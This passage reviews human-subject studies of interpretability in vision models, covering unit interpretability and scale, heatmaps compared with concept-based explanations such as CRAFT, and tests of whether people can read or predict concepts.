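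In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later tested whether larger vision models have units that are easier to understand. They collected answers from more than 1,900 people about 767 units in nine models. The models had 7 to 89 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more.

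People answered correctly about 80% of the time when they had photographs as references, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old by then. Synthetic images were less helpful for every model, although they helped more when the network had been trained to resist adversarial changes.

The 80% also makes the units seem easier to understand than they are. The two new photographs were among those in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. People had recognised what activates a unit most without understanding its lower activations, which Oikarinen and Weng found account for most of a neuron's effect. The study tested only single units, so items from a sparse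 autoencoder might do better.

### Concepts compared with heatmaps

Kim and colleagues, who proposed concept activation vectors, also tested heatmaps on people. They showed 50 participants captioned photographs with maps from Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants ranked the two correctly only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is evidence against heatmaps for that task, but not evidence for concept scores, which the researchers did not test on people.

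*CRAFT* (2022) makes the comparison directly. The method cuts photographs into crops and factorises the network's activations into a small number of concepts. It shows each concept as a set of crops and can add a map of where the concept appears. Participants then did the three prediction tasks that Colin and colleagues had designed:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
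| Best heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, crops and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Concepts with maps helped people much more than heatmaps did on the huskies and wolves, but hardly more on the leaves. The heatmap scores are identical to those of Colin and colleagues, so the comparison is with people from the earlier experiment rather than a new random group. This could affect the result for the leaves but is unlikely to explain the large gap on the huskies.

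For the foxes, people did worse with the crops than with no explanation, even though the crops were meant to show what to look for. This counts against the idea that heatmaps fail because they don't show that. The extracted concepts may have missed the difference between the two foxes, or people may not have noticed it in the crops.

How useful an explanation appears also depends on what it is compared with. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 240 people. The researchers generated synthetic images so that they knew which attributes a model relied on and could measure whether participants' beliefs about it were true. Participants who simply compared images with the model's predictions identified these attributes better than those who received concept-based explanations. Counterfactual explanations, which show how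 an image would have to change to alter the prediction, did about as well as the simple comparison overall and better for some attributes.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied classifiers that predict named concepts and then use them to predict the class, so a user can change a concept and see how the predicted class responds. Participants made fewer such changes when they also had saliency maps. The paper takes this as a sign that the maps gave enough insight, but participants may also have checked the model less because the maps seemed convincing.

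### Whether people can read a concept

Several recent studies test whether people can recognise a concept. The 58 participants in *ConEx* (2026) matched a highlighted part of an image to one of five candidate concepts and described the concepts in a word or two. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people picked out the image that did not belong in a set and named what the others had in common. *FaCT* (2025) collected 38 complete responses on how interpretable concepts were, and showed the same concepts to different people with and without maps of the relevant pixels. These tasks can reveal concepts that people don't understand, but someone could complete them perfectly without knowing whether the classifier uses the concept.

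The choice of unit can make a representation much easier to read without making it noticeably better at prediction. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a 2012 experiment in which Murphy and colleagues compared two ways of representing words as lists of numbers. Both predicted human behaviour and brain activity about equally well. On a test of whether people could interpret the individual numbers, precision was 92% for the one that used sparse combinations and 46% for the other.

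*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tests prediction as well as naming. Its 21 initial participants looked at five images that strongly activated an item from a sparse autoencoder, named the concept, and then predicted how active the item would be in image patches. This took 25 minutes on average for only two items, one for bare branches and one for water. Both were among the most active items, so they may be easier to interpret than the others.
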